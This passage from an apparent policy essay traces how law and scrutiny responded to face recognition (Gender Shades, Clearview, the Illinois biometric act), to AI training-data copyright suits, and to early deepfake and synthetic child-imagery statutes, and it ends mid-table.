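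Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned people to compare groups. In one set designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

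The table gives the share of people in each group and the highest error rate of any of the three programs.

| Group | Share of the 1,270 people | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.8% |

The program that did worst on darker-skinned women got about 94 of 271 wrong, while the one that did worst on lighter-skinned men got about 3 of 385 wrong. Poor photographs probably don't explain the gap, since these were official portraits of people facing the camera. Differences between countries' portraits could matter, because most of the darker-skinned members came from Africa and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Europe. But the gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, whose parliament has members from both groups.

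Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so these error rates are not direct evidence about false arrests. Later audits, including NIST's, found disparities in recognition too. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots.

These findings fit poorly with the idea that scrutiny arrives once a technology becomes useful, because much of the criticism was that face recognition didn't work. Raji and Fried list some of the failures. In eight London trials between 2016 and 2018, 96% of the people the software flagged as suspects were the wrong people. New York's transport authority abandoned a pilot that identified no one correctly.

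A fairly accurate program can still produce a figure like 96%. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist. If the program spots all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it raises about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are false. The program would do well on a laboratory test and still send police after the wrong person about nine times out of ten. So scrutiny may have followed deployment rather than a capability threshold. Good test results persuaded agencies to buy the technology, and its failures in use then gave critics evidence against it.

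### What researchers did about their data

MS-Celeb-1M was one of the datasets that followed DeepFace. Microsoft published it in 2016, with about ten million photographs from the web of about 100,000 people. Despite its name, it included journalists, academics and some critics of surveillance as well as celebrities. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported on it, but by then other groups had copies.

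Researchers had by then been scraping the web for face datasets for 12 years. Labeled Faces in the Wild used the same basic method in 2007 without causing a comparable public controversy, but it was about 700 times smaller, and the systems that used it were not good enough to find many people. The practice became controversial when the datasets were larger and the software worked better, as the weak form of the claim predicts.

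Gebru also worked on a remedy. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which she and several colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposes that every dataset come with a document explaining why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and what it should not be used for. The idea comes from electronics, where even cheap components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. A datasheet doesn't make up for a failure to ask for consent, but it lets later researchers see that nobody asked.

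Conferences then began to ask authors similar questions. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required papers to discuss their possible effects on society and allowed reviewers to refer a paper for a separate ethics review. Its checklist the following year included a question about whether authors had discussed the consent of people in their data. Counts of ethics words in titles cannot detect this change, because the share of papers about responsible AI could stay at 8% while researchers writing the other 92% had to answer new questions.

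### Bans and Clearview

In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition, and several other US cities passed similar bans around that time. San Francisco's ban does not apply to private companies, whereas an Illinois law passed 11 years earlier applies to companies but not to public agencies.

Clearview AI sold its service to both. It downloads photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a list of numbers, as the federal appeals judge Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI*. A customer who uploads a stranger's picture gets back other photographs of that person, with links to the pages they came from. These can reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. Most people first heard of the company in January 2020, when *The New York Times* published an exposé.

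The public found out on that date, but Clearview had been selling access before then. Police officers and shops could use the capability while the people in the photographs knew nothing about it. A product like this can become generally available without a public launch, so critics may be late simply because nobody has told them.

People filed several class actions soon after the story was out, and a judicial panel eventually sent eleven cases to a court in Illinois. The ACLU sued separately under the Illinois Act and settled in May 2022. In the settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Act. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using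 Clearview months before publishing a notice for six accounts for missing-person investigations.

European regulators also acted under existing law. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the British authority fined it £7.5 million. Collecting the fines has been harder. The Court of Appeal in London scheduled three days in October 2026 to hear the British case, which Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes as a test of how far UK law can reach firms abroad. UK law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview says that its technology does not do this, and that an order to delete the data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The second argument illustrates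 what Collingridge meant by entrenchment, because everything the company sells depends on photographs it took without asking.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has specifically banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban took effect five years after the exposé and 11 years after DeepFace.

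### The price of a scan

In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act each time it scans someone without consent. An employee who scans a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years makes 2,500 scans, which could come to $2.5 million at $1,000 per scan. The ruling could have cost White Castle as much as $17 billion, according to Capitol Fax's *The bitter and puzzling BIPA fight* (2023).

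The court recognised the danger of "annihilative liability" and left the legislature to deal with it. After pressure from business groups, the legislature amended the Act in August 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The change reduces the hypothetical employee's claim from $2.5 million to $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also applies to cases already pending when the amendment passed, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. State appeals courts had not yet considered the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* came out.

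The legislators of 2008 had set the amounts without discussing what they might add up to. An early law can get the principle right but badly misjudge how much violators should pay, although in this case the legislature corrected that 16 years later and kept the principle.

Courts are still working out what the Act covers. It applies to companies "in possession of" biometric data, which clearly described Pay By Touch and its database. It is less clear whether the phrase describes the maker of a phone that sorts its owner's photographs by face. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge held that encrypted face data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's, though the judge also removed one of the three groups of claimants. Samsung won a similar case because its users had not plausibly alleged that the company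 had their data, as Law360 reports in *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

### Late scrutiny or an early law?

The table compares the main events with the publication of DeepFace.

| Event | Kind of scrutiny | Year | Against DeepFace (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Protection Directive | Binding rule, all personal data | 1995 | 19-year lead |
| Illinois Act | Binding rule, biometric data | 2008 | 6-year lead |
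| Study of bias in police systems | Early writing | 2012 | 2-year lead |
| First class actions in Illinois | Litigation | 2015 | 1-year lag |
| Gender Shades | Research audit | 2018 | 4-year lag |
| San Francisco ban | Binding rule, city agencies | 2019 | 5-year lag |
| EU ban on untargeted scraping | Binding rule, face databases | 2025 | 11-year lag |

This case contradicts Margan's view that nobody can write a rule for something not yet invented. Illinois legislators named face scans in a statute six years before software could match faces almost as well as people can, and the statute later cost Facebook $650 million. A defender of the strong form could point out that cruder face recognition had been on sale since about 2000, and that the legislators were mainly worried about fingerprints. These facts make the Act less impressive as foresight, but the legislators did choose to include faces,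 so it was more than luck that the Act applied.

The weak form holds up much better. Apart from the two early statutes and some specialist research, nearly all the scrutiny came after 2014, including the lawsuits, audits, conference rules and bans. The Act had little visible effect until lawyers began using it.

The Clearview litigation gives a rough idea of how much it helped plaintiffs to have a law in place beforehand. The class actions covered people nationwide, but only Illinois residents could sue under a statute written for biometric data. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on older laws about privacy, publicity and computer crime, which the trial court called "novel and untested" in this setting. Everyone else had a general claim of unjust enrichment, which the appeals court considered speculative. This is evidence against Dickinson's view that general-purpose law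 is already good enough for AI, at least in the United States.

Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the parties agreed to give the claimants the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of that stake, each resident of the other three states five, and everyone else one. The appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. The judges accepted that differences in state law might well justify unequal payments, but nobody representing only the people with one share had agreed to the split.

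## Copyright and training data

Photographers usually owned the copyright in the pictures that face recognition researchers took from the web, but the best-known lawsuits over those pictures came from the people in them. Most lawsuits by writers, artists and publishers came later, once models trained on their work could produce more of the same kind.

Copyright raises two questions about AI. The first is who, if anyone, owns what a machine produces. The second is whether developers may copy protected works as training data, the material a model learns from. The British Parliament answered the ownership question in 1988, but no US court decided the training question until February 2025.

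### Who owns the output

The US Copyright Office reported in 1965 that people had already tried to register a piece of music and an abstract drawing made partly by computer. Congress later set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), whose 1978 final report treated the authorship of such works as a simple question. The commissioners considered a computer an inert tool, like a camera or a typewriter, so the author of its output was the person using it. They relayed a suggestion that machines creating works on their own were "too speculative to consider at this time".

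In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986), the American law professor Pamela Samuelson considered whether a computer-generated work should belong to the programmer, the user, both, the machine, or nobody. She chose the user, who causes the work to exist and has the most reason to bring it to the public.

Two years later, the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act gave the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The minister introducing the bill told the House of Lords he believed it would be the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence.

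Parliament passed this rule 34 years before image generators were released to the public, so it is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim. However, it has had very little use. In the one well-known case, decided in 2006, a judge gave the copyright in the screen images of a pool video game to the programmer instead of the player. The case doesn't settle who made the "arrangements" when someone types a prompt into an image generator, because both the user and the company that built it have a plausible claim. In the US, a federal appeals court held in 2025, 47 years after CONTU reported, that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

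On the second question, CONTU's report said that storing a protected work in a computer counts as copying it, but that a scholar should be free to do so for personal research as long as they erase the copy afterwards. The commissioners had in mind an individual scholar working on a single project.

### Reading by machine

A developer cannot train a model on a book without copying the book, and copying requires either permission or an exception. The main American exception is fair use, which judges decide case by case on four factors:

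- the purpose of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the work, since facts get less protection than fiction;
- how much the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Google tested this exception by scanning more than 20 million library books without asking their authors, so that people could search the text and see snippets. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued in 2005. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google. The judges found that the search tool gives people information about books, and that snippets don't replace the books, since even weeks of searching could recover no more than 16% of one.

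James Grimmelmann, another law professor, wrote in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016) that in this ruling and earlier ones about search engines and plagiarism checkers, courts had concluded, almost by accident, that copyright restricts reading by humans but not by computers. He thought the distinction made sense in principle but had odd consequences, since it favours anyone who can get a machine to do the reading.

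The Guardian reported the same year that Google had trained a language model on 11,000 novels, many of them romances, to make its software sound more conversational. The Authors Guild objected that this was a commercial use of the novels' expression, but it didn't sue. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Guild's Google Books appeal only five months earlier.

Benjamin Sobel used those novels as an example in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), where he argued that the rule for machine reading might not hold once machines could write. Google Books needed only facts about each book, such as which words appear on which page. Training a model to write requires the author's expression, which copyright protects, and the model may then compete with the author. Sobel thought either outcome would be bad, because a ruling against developers could ruin them and a ruling for them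 would give them other people's work for free.

Legislators acted at about the same time, mostly to help researchers and companies search large collections for patterns. Their laws include text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying for computer analysis. Japan already had one from 2009, which it widened in 2018. Anyone there may now copy a work, for profit or not, as long as the purpose isn't for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

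The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations and institutions such as libraries may mine any work they can lawfully read, and a contract cannot take that right away. Everyone else may also mine such works unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

By the end of 2019, scholars had set out most of the argument, an authors' organisation had complained, and two large jurisdictions had legislated. This happened before the public could use a capable text or image generator, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. But the new laws permitted copying, and nobody had yet used the law to stop a developer from training a model on somebody else's work.

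### From one suit to 128

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was the first to sue over training data. It sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence in May 2020, the month in which OpenAI published its paper on the text generator GPT-3. Ross had trained a legal search engine on material derived from Westlaw and was already selling it to lawyers. The suit therefore came well before chatbots, but after the product it concerned.

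Lawsuits over generative models began in November 2022, when programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a code-suggestion tool that had gone on general sale five months earlier. The programmers accused the companies of removing authors' names and licence terms and of breaking the licences under which they had shared their code, but not of copyright infringement.

Three artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, five months after the release of Stable Diffusion, the best-known generator at the time. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, in London and then in Delaware within a few weeks. Novelists first sued OpenAI in June 2023. The Authors Guild followed in September and The New York Times in December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), 13 months after the release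 of ChatGPT.

Copyright owners sued quickly, between five and thirteen months after each product's release, whereas the Illinois biometric law went almost unused for seven years. Copyright law already applied nationwide, and large publishers, agencies and studios employ lawyers to enforce it.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), run by a law professor, keeps a count of US copyright suits against AI companies. The table gives five of its totals and the pace of new suits they imply.

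| Date | US suits so far | New suits a month since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 39 | |
| 16 September 2025 | 51 | 2 |
| 25 December 2025 | 72 | 6 |
| 14 February 2026 | 81 | 5 |
| 19 July 2026 | 128 | 9 |

The July figure is the latest total from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more AI copyright suits filed that month. If plaintiffs filed eight or nine suits a month after July, the total at the end of November was around 165.

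The number of suits can differ from the number of disputes, because the courts have combined a dozen of the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft into one, and some plaintiffs sue several companies over the same works. The range of plaintiffs has widened. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists a July 2025 suit in which two makers of pornographic films allege that Meta downloaded at least 2,396 of their films.

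The pace of new copyright suits tripled in the autumn of 2025. That September, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Copyright claims also expire after three years, so anyone with a claim over models from late 2022 had reason to file soon. No new capability explains the increase very well. Money and deadlines seem to have affected the number of suits more than the technology did, as in Illinois, where a 2019 ruling set off a wave of biometric suits.

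### Why authors waited

Authors could have sued over generative models earlier than they did. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed two collections of "internet-based books" that supplied 16% of the text the model was trained on. In December 2020, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published a training dataset called the Pile. EleutherAI disclosed in its paper that one part, Books3, which contained nearly 200,000 books, came from a private file-sharing site. No author went to court over a language model for another two and a half years.

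One reason is that authors had no evidence of copying to show a judge. A novelist in 2020 had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and nothing it wrote would have been traceable to a particular book. The later plaintiffs all had examples to present. Programmers had caught Copilot reproducing a famous piece of video game code, including the comments. Stable Diffusion produced pictures with a smeared version of Getty's watermark, and The New York Times attached to its complaint 100 examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word.

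Authors also could not point to any lost income in 2020, when nobody was buying machine-written novels. By September 2023, concern about such books had led Amazon to limit self-publishers to three new titles a day.

The lack of a rich defendant is a weaker explanation. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Google was one of the richest companies in the world when it trained a model on 11,000 novels. The Authors Guild had just lost a ten-year lawsuit against Google, which probably deterred more potential plaintiffs than any developer's lack of money. Wealth better explains the later growth in the number of suits. Anthropic announced its settlement three days after announcing that it had raised $13 billion.

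The Ross case helps to separate these causes because two of them were absent when Thomson Reuters sued. Ross was a small company, and its search engine never showed users any of Westlaw's text. Some law firms, however, had switched from Westlaw to Ross. One case can't prove much, but this one suggests that a plaintiff who is losing customers will sue even when the defendant is poor and users can't see the copying.

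Thomson Reuters also found out what Ross had copied, but most authors didn't know whether their books were in a dataset until *The Atlantic* put a searchable list of Books3 online in September 2023. The first novelists to sue OpenAI had to infer from ChatGPT's accurate summaries that it had been trained on their books. Those who sued Meta had better evidence, because Meta's paper on Llama listed the Pile's books as a source of training data. Developers had reason to stop disclosing their sources, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of its training data.

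### Three rulings

The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 107 copyright suits against AI companies worldwide by mid-February 2026, but only seven decisions on training. The three American decisions that have drawn the most attention differ on why training might be lawful.

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the headnotes belong to Thomson Reuters. Ross Intelligence hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and Ross used the memos to train its program to match questions with the passages that answer them. These facts come from the appeal judgment by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise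 Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought that most of the case needed a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first time a US court ruled on fair use and AI training data. In a passage that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes, Bibas wrote that he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself, so he needed no expert to compare the texts. He also counted the harm to a possible market for training data, which other judges have declined to do.

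Three appeal judges upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) covers their reasoning on each fair use factor. Ross argued that its use was transformative because its customers never saw a headnote. The judges looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same.

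The judges distinguished Ross from Google Books because Google Books readers might go on to buy the book, whereas Ross wanted its customers to leave Westlaw. They also wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", since Ross could have drawn its questions from ten million free opinions but had used headnotes because it was quicker.

Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. Bibas had found the copying of 2,243 of these beyond dispute. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross hadn't needed any of them.

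*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, concerned Anthropic's use of books to develop a chatbot. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, beginning with Books3 in early 2021. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Judge William Alsup treated each kind of copying separately. He thought training Claude was highly transformative, because the model learned from the books to write something different and had not given users copies of them. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. The authors complained that Claude would flood the market with competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same.

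Alsup then let the authors sue as a class, and Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 works. US law allows awards of between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion in total. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

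The settlement, the largest in American copyright history, compensates authors for the pirated copies, but they lost on the question they had sued over. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer who buys a copy of each book owes nothing more. At $20 each, all 480,000 books would cost less than $10 million.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same San Francisco court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. He also ruled for the developer, but he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce competing books without limit. Chhabria thought the main danger was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could produce so many new ones that human authors sell fewer, even if it never copies a sentence. He expected this argument to win in many cases.

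The plaintiffs hardly made this argument. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their text and that they had lost licence fees. But Llama could not produce more than 50 words of any of their books, and Chhabria thought the argument about fees was circular. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, writes that under the ruling training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued.

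| | Ross | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer copied | Editors' summaries of court opinions | Books, some bought and some pirated | Pirated books |
| What it built | A search engine that writes nothing | The chatbot Claude | The Llama models |
| Was the training fair use? | No | Yes | Yes, on the evidence given |
| Main reason | Same purpose and direct competition | Training is transformative | No evidence of market dilution |
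| Position in 2026 | Upheld on appeal, rehearing sought | Settled for $1.5 billion | Trial due on other issues |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote in February that judges were coming to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreed sharply about much else. The Ross appeal is compatible with that because it concerned a product built for a single purpose, the same one as Westlaw's.

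### The appeal and the OpenAI cases

Lawyers disagree about how far the Ross decision extends. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. The judgment's own summary is much narrower and rests on direct competition for a highly similar purpose. Montgomery-Reeves calls the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect to see the decision's reasoning in disputes over generative AI almost immediately.

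Other companies treated *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* as more than a dispute about headnotes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page on the case lists 22 briefs from outsiders, even though Ross had shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the suit. Disney, Sony and Warner Bros. supported Thomson Reuters, while groups representing libraries and technology firms supported Ross.

In October Ross asked for time until 3 November to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross has since urged the full appeals court to take the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at each step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

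The combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026 both sides asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Samuelson, whose article on computer-generated works appeared forty years earlier, signed one that supported neither side.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI are seeking damages for 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling in early November. If each work qualified separately for the legal minimum of $750, damages would total $8.1 billion. The US Justice Department has told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

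The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. A chatbot that looks things up uses a publisher's text when a reader might otherwise have visited the publisher's site. Few people considered that use when they argued over Google Books.

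The Ross decision doesn't bind Stein, because New York is under a different appeals court, which ruled for Google in 2015. Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings don't bind him either. The precedent he has to follow is therefore the 2015 ruling, which concerned a search engine and came seven years before ChatGPT.

### What the early exceptions decided

Japan and the EU changed their copyright law before generative models were widely available and, as might be expected, have to some extent avoided this litigation. Of the 107 suits in February 2026, 81 were in the United States and 12 in Canada, which has no exception for data mining. That left 14 for the rest of the world, including Japan and the EU.

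The comparison is rough because Canada and the US also allow class actions and set damages by statute, and most of the defendants are American. Still, the exceptions have protected some developers. A German photographer sued LAION, the non-profit behind the image dataset used for Stable Diffusion. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal, partly because the EU's research exception covered what LAION had done.

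Elsewhere, copyright owners have sued over uses that the exceptions don't clearly cover. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The judges held that the data mining exception allows a developer to analyse a text but not to keep it inside a model. In Japan, three national newspapers sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2025 over articles it fetched to answer questions.

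It is harder to judge whether authors knew what they were giving up. Publishers knew quite a lot, as they had been arguing with European researchers about data mining since at least 2013, and the right to opt out was a concession to copyright owners. But the public campaigns over the 2019 directive were about other articles, on payments for news and filters for uploaded videos. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who steered the directive through, told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the directive was not conceived with generative AI in mind.

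An opt-out is also of little use to copyright owners who don't know that developers are copying works to train AI. Owners have to reserve their rights before the copying happens, because nobody has a practical way to remove one novel from a trained model. The EU's member states had until June 2021 to apply the directive. By then developers had been collecting books for years, but ChatGPT wasn't released until 17 months later. To opt out in time, a novelist would have needed to read the directive, anticipate chatbots and persuade every site that carried the book to post the right notice.

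In December 2024, after authors had seen generative AI products, the British government proposed letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, a rule close to the EU's. Musicians and newspapers campaigned against it. More than 10,000 people answered the government's online survey, of whom 3% supported the proposal and 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case. People who answer such surveys mostly have something to lose, so the figures don't measure British opinion, but they suggest that the European exception would have been much harder to pass if legislators had proposed it five years later. Harfield reports that an AI copyright proposal in Australia was meeting growing opposition in November 2026.

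The early exceptions prevented some lawsuits, largely by settling the main question in the developers' favour while most authors weren't paying attention. The Google Books ruling had a similar but weaker effect in the US, where a judge can still decide that a chatbot is different from a search engine. A European author who wants the exceptions changed has to persuade legislators to reopen the directive, which the European Commission is to review no sooner than June 2026.

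## Deepfakes

European legislators passed their data mining exceptions without chatbots in mind. In 1996, by contrast, the US Congress banned one use of a technology that hardly worked yet. The Supreme Court struck down most of the ban six years later.

The law was the Child Pornography Prevention Act. Federal law already banned sexual images made with actual children, and the Act added three more kinds:

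- any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor in sexual conduct;
- an innocent picture of an identifiable child that someone has altered to look sexual, which lawyers called morphing;
- anything advertised in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor in sexual conduct.

A morphed picture is close to a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The main difference is that in 1996 a person had to alter the picture by hand.

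In June 1996 Kevin Di Gregory, a Justice Department official, told senators that abusers would soon need only a cheap computer, ordinary software and a snapshot of a neighbour's child waiting for the bus. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1996), in its report *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995*, thought this was already largely true. Specialists at the Postal Inspection Service had told it that a home computer and $50 worth of software were enough, and a Canadian court had convicted a man who altered pictures from books and catalogues. The senators therefore believed they were responding to technology that already existed, although to a later reader they seem to have acted long before it matured.

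They also worried about trials. In 1993 a defendant named Kimbrough argued that software could make a photograph of an adult look like one of a child, so the government had to prove that each of his pictures showed a real minor. Prosecutors won by bringing to court some of the magazines the pictures had been scanned from. Di Gregory warned that this would not work for newer pictures, which had never been in a magazine.

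Some senators expected the Act to fail in court. Joe Biden, Edward Kennedy and Russell Feingold doubted that the government could ban a picture of a child who doesn't exist. Biden persuaded the committee to put pictures of identifiable children in a separate section, so that judges could keep that section if they struck down the rest.

### No crime and no victims

The First Amendment protects most sexual images, but not obscene ones or those made with real children. Judges must consider a whole work, including any artistic value, before calling it obscene, but they don't have to do this for images of real children. The Supreme Court made that exception in 1982 because of how people produce such images. Each one is a record of a child's abuse, and the chance to sell it gives people a reason to commit the abuse.

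In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court held that this reasoning does not extend to images made without children. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five of the nine justices that the Act banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". He added that its wording could cover a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

The government argued that the images were still harmful because abusers might use them to persuade children that sex with adults was normal, or might become more likely to abuse a child after looking at them. Kennedy called this link "contingent and indirect", since it depended on a later crime that might never happen. The government also feared that real abusers would go free by claiming that their photographs were computer-generated. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

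The lack of demonstrated harm mattered most to Clarence Thomas, whose separate opinion is available on FindLaw. He noted that the government could not name one defendant who had been acquitted by arguing that the images were computer-generated. He wrote that Congress should be free to pass a narrower law if technology made such acquittals a real problem. Sandra Day O'Connor looked at the same record and thought Congress did not have to wait for harm before legislating. She cited *Final Fantasy*, a 2001 film with computer-generated actors, to show why the government's concern was reasonable.

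Kennedy had a majority without Thomas, so a few acquittals would probably not have saved the Act as Congress wrote it. The case still shows a difficulty with early laws that Collingridge's dilemma leaves out. Di Gregory and the senators predicted some of the consequences fairly well, but the court demanded a direct link to harm, and they had little evidence of one.

Congress tried again in 2003 with a law covering computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of real minors (Ballotpedia, *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report*, 2025). The same law made it a crime to offer material as child pornography even if it is not, and the Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The earlier ban on morphed pictures stayed in force because nobody had challenged it in *Ashcroft*. That ban predates the word "deepfake" by 21 years and prohibits Americans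 from distributing sexual deepfakes of real children.

A similar law survived in Britain, which has no First Amendment. In 1994 Parliament extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", meaning computer images that look like photographs. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined AI-generated images from a single online forum and judged more than 2,500 of them to be illegal pseudo-photographs under the existing law.

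In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION's dataset contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. If a generator has learned from such images, Kennedy's premise that its pictures have no victims is also harder to defend.

### From film dubbing to a typed request

A year after the Act, researchers in California demonstrated a program called Video Rewrite, which made a person in existing footage appear to say new words. It cut the footage into short clips and labelled each with its speech sounds. It then picked clips whose mouth movements fitted a new soundtrack and blended those mouths into the original face. The researchers had to mark the lips and jaw by hand in only 26 of 14,218 frames. They thought the program would be useful for dubbing films.

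By 2016 an actor could control someone else's face live. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, a 2016 paper that they reposted four years later, treat the shape of a face as a sum:

shape = average face + identity + expression

Thies and colleagues' program uses 80 numbers to describe a face's identity and 76 to describe its expression. It estimates these numbers for the person in a YouTube video and for an actor in front of a webcam, then combines the first person's identity with the actor's expression. It draws the new face over the old one, taking the inside of the mouth from other moments in the same video. The researchers wanted the change to be "virtually impossible to notice", and they too suggested dubbing as a use, along with video calls.

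The face-swapping method that spread in late 2017 used deep learning. A neural network learns to reduce pictures of two people to the same kind of short description, covering features such as pose and expression, and to redraw each person from such a description. To swap faces, it reduces a frame of one person to a description and draws the other person from it, which changes the face but keeps the expression.

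A Reddit user called "deepfakes" made pornographic videos this way with the faces of famous actresses. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, writes that a forum for such videos opened on Reddit on 2 November 2017. Cole (2017) reported on the videos that December in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*, an article for the technology site Motherboard. According to Broadly, forum members had produced FakeApp by mid-January 2018, which let people without programming skills make such videos. The appearance of FakeApp is the best date for when the technique became generally available.

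The table shows how much less a faker needed over time.

| Date | System | Who could use it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Video Rewrite | Its makers | Footage of the person talking |
| 2016 | Face2Face | Its makers | A video of the person, and an actor with a webcam |
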